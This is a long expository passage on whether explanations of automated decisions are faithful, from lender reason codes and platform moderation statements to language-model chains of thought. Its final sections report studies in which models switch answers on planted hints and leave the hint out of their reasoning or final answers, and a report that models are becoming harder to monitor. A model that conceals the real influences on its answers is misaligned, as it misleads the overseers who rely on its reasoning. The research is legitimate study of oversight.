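Shanklin and colleagues prove that this kind of conflict is possible between any two of three common measures. Each measure uses s, the model's score in favour of the decision it made:

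- *Sufficiency* = s(applicant) − s(only the named factors kept). A low number is better, because the named factors alone should support the decision.
- *Comprehensiveness* = s(applicant) − s(the named factors removed). A high number is better, because the score should fall without them.
- *Infidelity* applies to explanations that give each factor a number. It is the average of (predicted change − actual change)² when someone alters the inputs, and a low number is better.

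Suppose an applicant has a bankruptcy, no income and many inquiries. The model adds 4 to the log-odds for a bankruptcy, a lack of income or both, and 1 for the inquiries, so her total is 5. One explanation names only the bankruptcy, and another names only the inquiries.

| | Names the bankruptcy | Names the inquiries | Which does better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | Bankruptcy |
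| Comprehensiveness | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 − 4 = 1 | Inquiries |

Infidelity can match either ranking, depending on the values each explanation assigns. Removing one factor at a time lowers her score by 0 for the bankruptcy, 0 for the missing income and 1 for the inquiries. An explanation that gives the inquiries a 1 and everything else a 0 matches all three changes, so its infidelity is 0. One that gives the bankruptcy a 4 and everything else a 0 has an infidelity of (16 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 5.7. If the first explanation had given the inquiries a 10 instead, its infidelity would be 27 and the bankruptcy explanation would rank higher. Comprehensiveness depends only on which factor the explanation names, so it would still rank the inquiries explanation higher.

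A vendor's report that a tool is "faithful" therefore means little unless the vendor names the measure. Shanklin and colleagues argue that more accurate measurement will not settle conflicts between measures, because the measures test different claims. The regulations only partly settle which of these claims a reason code expresses, since they require the principal reasons for a refusal but do not specify how to treat factors that act together.

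#### A factor worth 4 that drops off the notice

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilization raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency raises the log-odds by 3 and inquiries by 2.5, each independently of the other factors.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if the lender corrects this factor alone |
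|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Baseline Shapley divides the pair's joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries and omits both factors in the pair. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score the most. If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's utilization, the notice would give her no reason to check it. A notice with four reasons would avoid the problem here, but if the model had more factors, that notice could omit the pair too.

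A lender that ranks factors by the last column can leave out the largest cause of a refusal. Suppose the model adds a penalty of 4 if an applicant has a short history, high utilization or both, and she has both. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor scores zero. Baseline Shapley would give each factor 2.

Neither ranking works in both cases. Ranking by Shapley contributions avoids counting a joint effect twice, while ranking by the effect of correcting one input at a time is better for finding a damaging error in the file. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. A lender could report the joint effect as a single reason, "short credit history together with high utilization", but a form that lists the two separately has no box for it.

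### One refusal, two groups of passing applicants

In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how much the reference profile matters. Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper. The two simulated credit files with known true default risks, trained an XGBoost model on them, and sorted its inputs into six groups, such as delinquency and revolving credit (mainly credit cards). They ran the simulation five times and used baseline Shapley to explain 400 refusals in each run.

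One study compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. One version drew the 50 at random. The other chose the 50 whom the model treated most like the applicant, measured by how often its decision trees sorted them into the same place. Both versions follow the advice to compare applicants with people near the pass mark, but the leading reason for refusal differed between them for 32% of applicants.

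Errors in the model had much less influence. With the reference applicants held fixed, the trained model and the true risk formula gave the same leading reason for 93% of refusals. Replacing XGBoost with either of two similar programs left the leading reason unchanged for 94% to 97% of refusals. These figures are far higher than the agreement between models in the FinRegLab study, but the tree models here were very similar and were compared only on which of six broad groups ranked first.

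One applicant, whom the researchers picked as an extreme case, had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her credit limit.

| | Contribution against random passing applicants | Contribution against similar passing applicants | Conditional weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 | 2.01 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

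The random group used 53% of their credit limits on average, the same as she did, so revolving credit could not explain why they passed and she failed. Only about half of them had any delinquency. Everyone in the similar group had a delinquency, but they used only 27% of their limits, so revolving credit became the main reason. The contributions add up to the full gap in both cases, so an auditor could not decide which list to prefer by checking the arithmetic.

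The random group also produces an odd second reason, the age of her file, which counts against her even though her oldest account goes back more than 24 years. The researchers had built a rule into the simulation that makes a young file less risky at high utilization, and the model learned it. "Length of credit history" would be a faithful code, but a US notice doesn't have to say whether the history was too long or too short, so she would almost certainly assume hers was too short.

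The revolving credit group combines her balance, limit and utilization, so a large contribution from the group does not show whether the reason code should cite a high balance, a low limit or high utilization.

Two companion manuscripts by Sudjianto, both dated September 2026, cover how to choose comparable passing applicants. One is about models built from decision trees, and the other is about neural networks that process an applicant's monthly history.

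#### Weight of evidence is not a reason

The last column of the table uses a method that needs no passing applicants. Scorecard builders have long used *weight of evidence*, which measures how much more common a category is among people who default than among people who repay. It gives a utilization of 85% the same value whether the rest of the file is clean or full of late payments. Sudjianto and Burakov study a *conditional* version, which measures how much an item changes the odds of default given the rest of the applicant's file. If people with otherwise identical files have a 10% chance of default, and her card data raise it to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25. The conditional weight of evidence is the logarithm of that factor, 0.81.

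In the simulation, where the true values were known, the researchers' best method for models of this kind had typical errors of 0.09 to 0.18, depending on the group. It nearly always got the direction right when the evidence was strong. The traditional version got the direction right in only 28% of the cases where the age of the file mattered.

Sudjianto and Burakov say that the measure of evidence does not supply the reasons to print on a notice. It describes what an item reveals about the risk of default, whereas a notice has to explain the score the lender used. Suppose a file records the same late payment in two places. Each record adds nothing once the other is known, so both have a conditional weight of zero, even if the late payment caused the refusal. Among the simulated refusals, delinquency contributed 0.85 to the score gap on average, but its conditional weight was only 0.47.

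The researchers also used real data from FICO, the credit scoring company, on 9,443 borrowers with home equity credit lines. Delinquency was the leading reason for 39% of refusals, revolving debt for 32% and age of file for 20%. The researchers chose the cutoff for refusal themselves, and the data include no actual notices to compare with these reasons. The researchers also do not report how often the leading reason changed with the reference group for these borrowers, so the 32% figure for such changes comes only from simulated applicants.

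### Could a lender choose the method that suits it?

If two defensible methods give different reasons, a lender can pick the one with the more convenient result. Shanklin and colleagues cite Bordt and colleagues' *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) for the objection that the ambiguity of such explanations can let a provider select ones that are hard to contest.

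A factor disappears from the reasons when the reference applicants have the same value for it as the applicant. A lender that did not want to mention utilization could therefore compare the applicant with the overdue account to people who also used half of their limits. It would not have to alter the model or report a false number. The lender could also change the reasons through grouping or the rule for dividing joint effects. If it could make these choices separately for each applicant, it would have a great deal of control over the reasons in its notices.

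An auditor can rerun a computed reason if the lender has declared the procedure. The declaration would have to cover the model version, the input groups, the reference applicants, the rule for joint effects and the number of reasons. If the lender draws its reference applicants at random, it also has to record whom it drew. Anyone with access to all this should get the same codes for the same file, and a mismatch would show that the lender had departed from its procedure. The auditor could also swap in another reference group and count how many notices change, which she cannot do with a loan officer's recollection of why he refused someone.

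Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that evaluations of faithfulness should report their choices and the reasons for them, so that others can scrutinize both. Such reporting helps an examiner more than an applicant, who sees only the codes and has no access to the model. A lender could still declare a convenient method at the outset and apply it to everyone, but the examiner could then challenge that specific choice, for example by asking why the lender compares people who use half of their credit limits only with others who do the same.

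## What happens when the true reason is not on the list?

Suppose a lender has correctly computed that its model refused a woman a loan because of her occupation, and must now state that reason. None of the 23 named reasons on the CFPB's main sample form mentions occupation, so the form has a coverage gap. The lender can tick the nearest code, perhaps "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". It can tick the catch-all "Other" and leave the line next to it blank. Or it can write the true reason on that line or print it as a new entry on its forms.

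| The lender's choice | What the applicant learns | What an auditor counting codes finds |
|---|---|---|
| Tick the nearest code | A false reason | One more refusal for low income |
| Tick "Other" and write nothing | Nothing | One more refusal without a stated reason |
| Add "type of occupation" | The true reason | A new code, or an "Other" with a note to read |

Ticking the nearest code does the most harm because it hides that the true reason is missing from the list. The woman may ask for a smaller loan next time and get the same answer, and the auditor won't see the problem in the totals. A blank "Other" is useless to the woman, but if the lender ticks it often, the auditor will at least notice that the list doesn't fit the lender's decisions.

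### What US lenders have to do

As the bank references example showed, Regulation B requires the lender to add the true reason instead of ticking the closest entry. If a lender often refuses people for a reason that the form lacks, such as "inadequate down payment" or "no deposit relationship with us", the CFPB advises changing the checklist. The CFPB does not treat its own list as complete. Its main form omits "type of occupation", but the same appendix includes it as one of four example reasons in a sample letter for lenders that use credit scoring.

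The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied these rules to AI and other complex models. Such models can use data that applicants would not expect a lender to look at, so the true reason is more likely to be missing from a standard form. The circular gave the example of a lender that refuses an applicant because of her profession. If the lender reported the reason as "insufficient projected income", it would probably break the law, even if it believed that her profession mattered because it indicated her future earnings. The applicant might already earn plenty, and she would not know that her profession had counted against her.

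The circular also covered reasons that are true but too broad. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably not specific enough. The lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods she bought. The CFPB cited a 2008 lawsuit in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and nightclubs.

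In *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), two lawyers at the firm Covington & Burling, criticised the circular from the industry's side. They accepted the basic rule against ticking the closest factor, which they called well established, but objected to the shopping example. They argued that requiring details of a customer's purchases would in effect make the lender explain how or why a factor counted, which the official interpretation does not require. They also complained that the CFPB had consulted nobody, had created uncertainty instead of resolving it, and was hostile to new technology.

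The conflict with the official interpretation is less clear than they suggest, because "purchases at pawn shops" names a factor without explaining how or why it mattered, just as "length of residence" does. Their argument is stronger on specificity, because the regulation does not state how narrowly a lender has to name a factor. The circular called specificity "particularly important" for complex algorithms, whereas a 2022 circular had said that the same requirements applied whatever method the lender used. A lender could reasonably wonder whether "purchasing history" would have been acceptable from a loan officer.

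Mogilnicki and Stein also warned that the agency's next leaders could easily rescind guidance issued without consultation. Nineteen months later, on May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with 65 other documents. According to Forvis Mazars' *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, & Advisory Opinions*, the agency gave general reasons, such as reducing compliance burdens and cutting back its own enforcement, and called the withdrawals "not necessarily final". It did not say that either circular had misread the law. The CFPB's comments on the sample forms were still in the regulation in August 2026, so a lender that reports low income when the true reason was the applicant's profession still breaks the rule against ticking the closest factor. It is less clear whether "purchasing history" is specific enough.

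### How much can nine codes express?

Mortgage lenders also report their reasons to the government, under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and for this they use a shorter list. It has eight named reasons: debt-to-income ratio, employment history, credit history, collateral, insufficient cash, unverifiable information, incomplete application and denial of mortgage insurance. The ninth code is "Other", which comes with space for a description. A lender can give up to four codes for each refusal. If the order doesn't matter, the number of possible statements is

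C(9,1) + C(9,2) + C(9,3) + C(9,4) = 9 + 36 + 84 + 126 = 255

where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k codes from nine. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Eight bits can distinguish 256 possibilities, so a lender's codes carry just under 8 bits at most.

In practice, reason codes carry much less information than they could. Horowitz, Ky and Starling (2024) studied confidential mortgage records from 2018 to 2021 at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis for their paper *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don’t explain racial disparities*. About 85% of the refusals had only one code, 12% had two, 2% had three and 0.3% had four. Even if lenders had used every combination of a given size equally often, the codes for an average refusal would have carried only about 4.2 bits of information, as much as a choice among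 18 equally likely statements.

The reasons behind a refusal can vary far more than a short list of codes can show. In Blattner and Spiess's tests, each tool picked four inputs out of as many as 652, which allows about 7.5 billion different sets, or 33 bits. With any short list, many of these sets must share the same codes. Often this does no harm, since few applicants need to know whether the model used their record of payments 30 days late or 60 days late. It does harm when two reasons under the same code call for different responses, such as paying a debt and disputing an entry that belongs to someone else.

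Combining codes does not solve the separate problem of a reason missing from the list. None of the 255 statements means "because of her occupation" unless the lender ticks "Other" and explains. Even a list with hundreds of entries could lack the one that a particular applicant needs.

#### Longer lists and agreement between coders

Adding entries closes gaps, but it also gives people more chances to disagree. Suppose two loan officers read the same file and both tick "credit history". If the lender replaces that entry with "late payments", "short credit history" and "recent inquiries", one officer may choose "late payments" and the other "short credit history". Officers who agree on a narrow entry would also have agreed on the broad one that contains it, so splitting an entry cannot raise the rate of agreement if the officers understand both versions of the list in the same way. In practice,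 splitting might sometimes raise agreement, because a broad entry with a vague name can confuse people more than three clear ones.

In Blattner and Spiess's study, the SHAP tools' reasons also overlapped more when the categories were broader, though loan officers might behave differently.

The main advantage of codes for an overseer is that she can count them, but the counts are less reliable when coders disagree. If one branch of a bank reports "short credit history" twice as often as another, the branches may have different applicants, or their staff may choose differently between two similar codes. A broader code would make the comparison more reliable but less informative.

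### "Other" in mortgage refusals

"Other" lets a lender give a reason that is not on the list, as long as the lender writes something specific in the description. Horowitz and colleagues found the code on 15.5% of the refusals in their sample, which covered ordinary 30-year loans for people buying a home to live in. Over a quarter of the descriptions contained "program", "product" or "ineligible", which suggests that the applicant did not qualify for a particular type of loan, although the descriptions did not identify the loan. Over 28% contained "requested", "credit" or "terms", often in stock sentences saying that the lender does not grant credit "on the terms and conditions you have requested", which only repeat that the lender refused.

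Lenders also used "Other" unevenly. The researchers compared refused applicants with similar incomes, credit scores, debt-to-income ratios, loan amounts and loan-to-value ratios.

| Refused applicants | More likely than similar White applicants to get "Other" | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.0% | 1.5 |
| Asian | 15.8% | 2.3 |
| Latino | 21.1% | 3.1 |

Applicants of colour were therefore more likely to get "Other", the code that gives them the least to dispute. In the audit by Agarwal and colleagues, some language models also chose "Other" more often for homes in neighbourhoods where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian.

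The difference could mean that some lenders used "Other" to hide their real reasons, but a gap in the list could also produce it. The list has no code for immigration status, so a lender that refuses someone over a residence permit has to choose "Other". Immigration terms appeared in over 7% of the "Other" descriptions for Asian and Latino applicants and in just over 1% of those for Black and White applicants. These descriptions accounted for 1.3% of all refusals of Latino applicants and 1.2% of all refusals of Asian applicants. That could account for roughly a third of the difference for Latino applicants and a little under half of the difference for Asian applicants. It explains none of the difference for Black applicants. If a list lacks a reason that mostly affects one group, that group will get the catch-all code more often even when every lender is honest.

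The records also contain a possible sign that lenders tick the nearest code. Even after the researchers adjusted for the debt-to-income ratio itself, lenders gave that ratio as a reason 2.5 percentage points more often for Black applicants than for White ones. Housing's share of the debt does not seem to explain the gap, because the researchers' estimates of that share did not differ much between the two groups. Some lenders may have used the code as a convenient label for something else, or they may have had better grounds that the data do not record, such as details of the applicants' other debts.

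The researchers did not see the loan files, so they could not establish whether any particular code was true. But the study gave lenders and regulators specific patterns to investigate. The public version of the mortgage records includes the reasons, so others can study them too. The St. Louis Fed's *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* draws on public records of more than 30 million applications from 2018 to 2024.

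### Billions of reasons from online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced a much larger collection of coded reasons. When an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that the statement must give the facts the platform relied on, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it. The platform also submits the statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Each submission combines fixed fields with free text. One compulsory field is the category of the violation, which the platform picks from a list. The list had 14 entries when the database opened in September 2023 and now has 17.

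The early list included "scope of platform service", a catch-all code that covered nudity, banned goods, and restrictions by age, place or language. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) measured how often eight large social media platforms used it. The average was 43% in the database's first 100 days and 41% in a similar period a year later. YouTube and Snapchat cut their use of it sharply, while Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X increased theirs. Platforms could have added detail in the optional fields, but four of the eight never filled in any of them, and the others rarely did.

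The researchers examined 1.58 billion statements to find out whether platforms had changed their moderation around the European Parliament elections of June 2024, and for the most part they couldn't tell. On May 10, for example, TikTok suspended an unusually large number of accounts, but its statements were too generic for the researchers to tell whether the suspensions had anything to do with the elections. LinkedIn was the exception because it used a specific code. On September 11 it recorded a wave of action against comments under the category "negative effects on civic discourse or elections". The comments dated from about mid-July, between the parliamentary elections and the choice of the Commission's president, so the researchers concluded that the wave was related to the elections.

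#### Why platforms choose the catch-all

A platform may choose a vague code to save effort, to avoid scrutiny, or because it has not finished matching its own categories to the EU's. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found that about 83% of YouTube's early statements had a keyword and that the keyword was always "other". YouTube explained that its "mapping has not yet been completed", so its moderators may have had precise reasons that the database did not record.

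The list itself may also lead platforms to choose the catch-all, which is currently called "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that over 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms and not a law. Every breach of a specific rule in the terms is also a breach of the terms, so a platform that removes an advertisement for a banned product can truthfully choose either "unsafe products" or the catch-all. Two of the catch-all's official subcategories, age restrictions and goods that the platform does not allow, also fit other categories.

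The list also has real gaps. Its 14 specific categories all describe harmful or illegal content, but platforms enforce other rules too, such as who may open an account or how sellers must prove their identity. A marketplace that removes a seller for failing an identity check has no suitable category. An encyclopedia has little use for many of the categories, and Wikipedia's terms seemed to match only two of the 14.

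To test the list separately from platforms' motives, Ranucci and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 sort passages from 447 policy documents of 31 services into the 17 categories. The model assigned the catch-all category most often, in 21.4% of all assignments, and often alongside a specific category. Fear of regulators can't explain the model's choices, so the researchers suggest that the list's design is partly responsible for vague reporting. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because only 12% of the model's catch-all labels in a small sample matched those of a human annotator, who was one of the researchers. The overlaps in the official list are better evidence because anyone can check them.

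Free text has not made up for the list's shortcomings. *The DSA Transparency Database* excludes the text fields from its analysis because a few days' worth proved uninformative for its questions. Ranucci and colleagues cite other research that found the free-text explanations were often formulaic and machine-generated. A platform that sends millions of statements a week is unlikely to write each one from scratch. Its explanations can become as repetitive as codes, and they are harder to count if every platform has its own stock phrases.

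An "other" code can still work well when it comes with a short, specific note. The list of content types includes images, videos and text but not accounts. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that more than 75% of the statements from Facebook and Instagram gave the content type as "other", always with the note that it was an account. Anyone can count those statements, and the Commission can see from them that the list needs an entry for accounts. Pinterest also chose "other" for all of its 169 million statements, and nearly always wrote "Pin" in the note. A Pin can be an image or a video, and the list has entries for both, so the note was less useful than the codes it replaced.

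#### What researchers found by counting

Because the reasons are in fixed fields, outsiders can check them against each other and against what the platforms report elsewhere. X stated that people had detected and judged almost every item in its submissions without software, and had acted on each item the day it appeared. Nearly all these items were synthetic media such as deepfakes, which are hard to spot by eye in large numbers. Shahi and colleagues considered X's account implausible. They note that X's lack of transparency was one reason the Commission opened formal proceedings against the company in December 2023. X was still reporting the same way in the second half of 2025.

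Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million statements from that half-year with the summary reports that the same platforms have to publish, for which the EU had just introduced standard templates. Facebook's figures for actions taken on its own initiative under its own terms were fairly close, at 184 million in the database and 172 million in its report. YouTube, excluding advertisements, had 170,000 in the database and 30 million in its report. LinkedIn had 150,000 in the database and 4 million in its report. The researchers could not say which figures were right, or whether the platforms had made mistakes or counted different things.

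Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, examined the database's design and 3.52 billion statements, and concluded that it falls short of its objectives, partly because it lacks key data for scrutinising decisions. It leaves out the posts themselves to protect users' privacy, so nobody outside the platform can check whether a removed post broke the rule the platform cited. *Trading nuance for scale?* is more positive, concluding that, despite its shortcomings, the database gives researchers and civil society a new way to examine platforms. Both assessments seem fair, because outsiders can use the codes to find suspicious patterns across millions of decisions but usually need the underlying record to judge a single one.

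### "Furtive movements"

A court in New York had both counts of the codes and testimony about what they meant. The city's police officers recorded each street stop on a form with boxes for their reasons, such as "fits description", "suspicious bulge" and "furtive movements". The form also had a box for other reasons and a line for the suspected crime. The department entered the forms into a database, which became central evidence in *Floyd v. City of New York*, a class action over 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012.

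US police need reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, to stop someone, but the tick-box reason "furtive movements" could mean almost anything. One officer testified that it might include changing direction, walking a certain way or being fidgety. A supervisor who saw the ticked box could not tell which of these the officer had seen, or whether he had seen anything. Officers also became careless about writing down the suspected crime. The share of stops for which they named no specific crime rose from 1% in 2004 to 36% in 2009.

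Jeffrey Fagan, a Columbia University professor who testified for the people suing the city, sorted the stops by whether the reasons ticked on the form could justify them. He took the officers at their word, so a false tick counted in their favour. In August 2013, Judge Shira Scheindlin ruled that the city had violated the constitutional rights of people its officers had stopped. She found that at least 200,000 of the stops had lacked reasonable suspicion, and thought the true number was probably far higher. According to the database, 88% of stops had led to neither an arrest nor a summons.

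The boxes made it easy for an officer to justify a stop without describing anything he saw, but they also let Fagan test the justifications for millions of stops. A supervisor might have learned much more about a single stop from a written paragraph. In her remedies order, Scheindlin told the department to revise the form so that officers also had to explain each stop in their own words.

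## How faithful are the explanations that language models write freely?

A language model that writes a paragraph about each decision can include details that no fixed code covers, but it can also make them up, as can an officer describing a stop in his own words. Since 2023, researchers have tested such explanations by changing something that might affect a model's answer and seeing whether its stated reasons reflect the change. The explanations usually contain real information about how the model decides, but they omit important influences often enough that an overseer can't rely on any single explanation without checking it.

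### Why a model can give a reason it did not use

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, then adjust it to give answers that people rate highly or that pass automatic checks. Suppose a lender's model reads an application and writes "Refuse", and the lender asks why. The model continues with text that its training makes likely at that point. Explanations of loan refusals usually mention debts, income or missed payments, so the model will probably mention whichever of these best fits the application. It might write the same sentence even if the applicant's postcode had made the difference to the decision. Neither stage of training normally compares the explanation with the calculations that produced the answer, and people who rate explanations can only judge whether they sound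 right.

The explanation could still be accurate, because the network that writes it also produced the answer, and some of the information that led to the answer may still be available when the network writes the explanation. Researchers have to measure how much of that information gets into the text.

A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help cause it, as when a model writes "her debts take up 60% of her pay" and then refuses the loan. An explanation written afterwards can't have caused the refusal, but it can still accurately describe what did.

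A chain of thought can be unfaithful in two ways. The model may effectively have settled on its answer before it starts writing, so the reasoning doesn't affect the answer. Or a factor the text never mentions may influence both the reasoning and the answer. For example, an applicant's postcode might lead the model to describe her debts as "worrying" when it would call the same debts "manageable" at another address.

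People also give sincere reasons that played no part in their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In a choice-blindness experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they often explained why they preferred the face they were now holding, sometimes citing details, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen did not have. A loan officer's explanation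 for refusing an application may likewise be no more reliable than a language model's.

### Does the model mention a hint that changed its answer?

The best-known test of faithfulness plants a reason that the researchers know about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a professor believes the answer is B.
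3. If the model switches to B, assume that the hint influenced it.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues popularized this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 reasoning tasks. Some prompts suggested an answer, while others included worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The models argued fluently for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the bias.

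Those models are long obsolete, but researchers found similar omissions in later models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

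*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models from nine developers, all with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. One kind only rearranged the options, and the other five added text. The five text hints changed 10,276 answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. It did in 70% of these cases, ranging from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size did not explain the differences, as two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56% and 81%.

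The rates also varied with the hint. The table compares the Sonnet judge with a looser method, which counted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, looser method |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% | 69% |
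| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 54% | 97% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% | 81% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79% | 88% |

The largest disagreement is over the professor. Most of the reasoning mentioned him, but the Sonnet judge often found that it did not present his opinion as the basis for the answer. A model might mention the professor's opinion, write that it will work through the question itself, and then produce an argument for his answer. A reader could easily conclude that the argument decided the answer. Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), adds a third method, which only searches for key phrases. On the same answers, the three methods gave overall rates of 70%, 74% and 83%.

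DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the studies, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. A figure such as "75% faithful" therefore means little on its own, but comparisons within a single study are more informative.

In Young's study, models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking a rule and least often those that presented an answer as the model's own earlier one. Young cites a sharper contrast from Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 95% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If models mainly mention influences that look suspicious, their reasoning is least likely to reveal ordinary ones, such as a previous reviewer's opinion in an applicant's file.

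#### Reasoning that the reader never sees

Many models produce a long chain of thought followed by a short final answer, and the person affected may see only the answer. Young searched both parts for words connected with the hint and found them in about 88% of the chains of thought but only about 29% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers.

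Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment in their answers. That seems too strong, because the prompt only asked the model to select an option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, if the lender keeps only the final answer, an overseer loses the text that was more likely to mention the real influence.

#### What the hint test can miss

A model that switches to the hinted answer may have done so by chance, since any change in wording can lead an uncertain model to choose another option. In some cases where the explanation omits the hint, the model may therefore not have relied on it. The test also covers only the influence that the researchers planted, so a model could acknowledge the professor every time and still never mention that it favours longer answers.

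The test has also become less useful as models have improved, because newer ones fall for the hints less often. Claude Opus 4 began to ignore them reliably, and Anthropic stopped using the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, calls this the vanishing signal problem and proposes a replacement for the test. A model that ignores a hint has no influence to disclose, so the test can show that newer models are harder to mislead but not whether their explanations are more faithful.

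### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

In a second kind of test, researchers let the model write its chain of thought, cut it short or insert a mistake, and then ask for the answer. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the missing or altered part.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' written reasoning short to see whether their answers changed. The answers changed less than 10% of the time on some sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. On most tasks, larger models depended less on what they had written.

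Reasoning can be true even if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can write out a correct derivation, and erasing it won't change her answer. The derivation would still be a poor guide to how she got there, because she remembered the result. When deleting a sentence does change the answer, the reasoning may still be incomplete. In the postcode example, the model may really have used its judgment that the debts were "worrying", so deleting that sentence could reverse the refusal even though the explanation omits the postcode.

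The tests suggest that written reasoning deserves more trust when the model needs it to complete the task. A model that can't solve a problem in one step has to work through the intermediate steps in the text, where a reader can see them. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cites research from Google DeepMind showing that chains of thought are more faithful in such cases. For example, a model that must add up five debts and compare the total with a limit may have to write the numbers down. But if it only has to decide whether an application "looks risky", it can probably do so without writing anything, and any reasoning it does write may have little to do with how it decided. Many decisions that lenders have to explain could be of this second kind.

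Mayne and colleagues warn against relying on necessity for long. As models improve, they can do more reasoning internally, so fewer tasks will require them to write out the steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a related trend. Tests of models before their release indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

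### Do explanations help predict other decisions?

A third kind of test changes the input and checks whether the model behaves as its explanation implies. If the explanation for refusing an applicant is her short employment, the model should be more likely to accept a similar applicant who has been employed longer. This test doesn't depend on misleading the model, and it works just as well for explanations written after the answer.

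#### Longer explanations mention more of everything

Siegel and colleagues ran the word-insertion test on 62 models ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. They added random adjectives and adverbs to questions and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed the answer. They tried 20,000 insertions on each of three sets of questions.

So that a model could not pass by repeating its whole input, the researchers also counted mentions of words that had made no difference. They measured the correlation between influence and mention with the phi coefficient:

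φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here a is the number of words that changed the answer and appear in the explanation, and b is the number that changed it but don't appear. For words that did not change the answer, c is the number that appear and d is the number that don't. Suppose 20 of 100 inserted words change a model's answer, and the model explains itself in two styles:

| | Long explanations | Short explanations |
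|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Other words mentioned | 40 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Share of influential words mentioned | 75% | 40% |
| φ | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The long explanations leave out fewer real influences than the short ones, but most of the inserted words they mention made no difference, while what the short ones mention is usually relevant.

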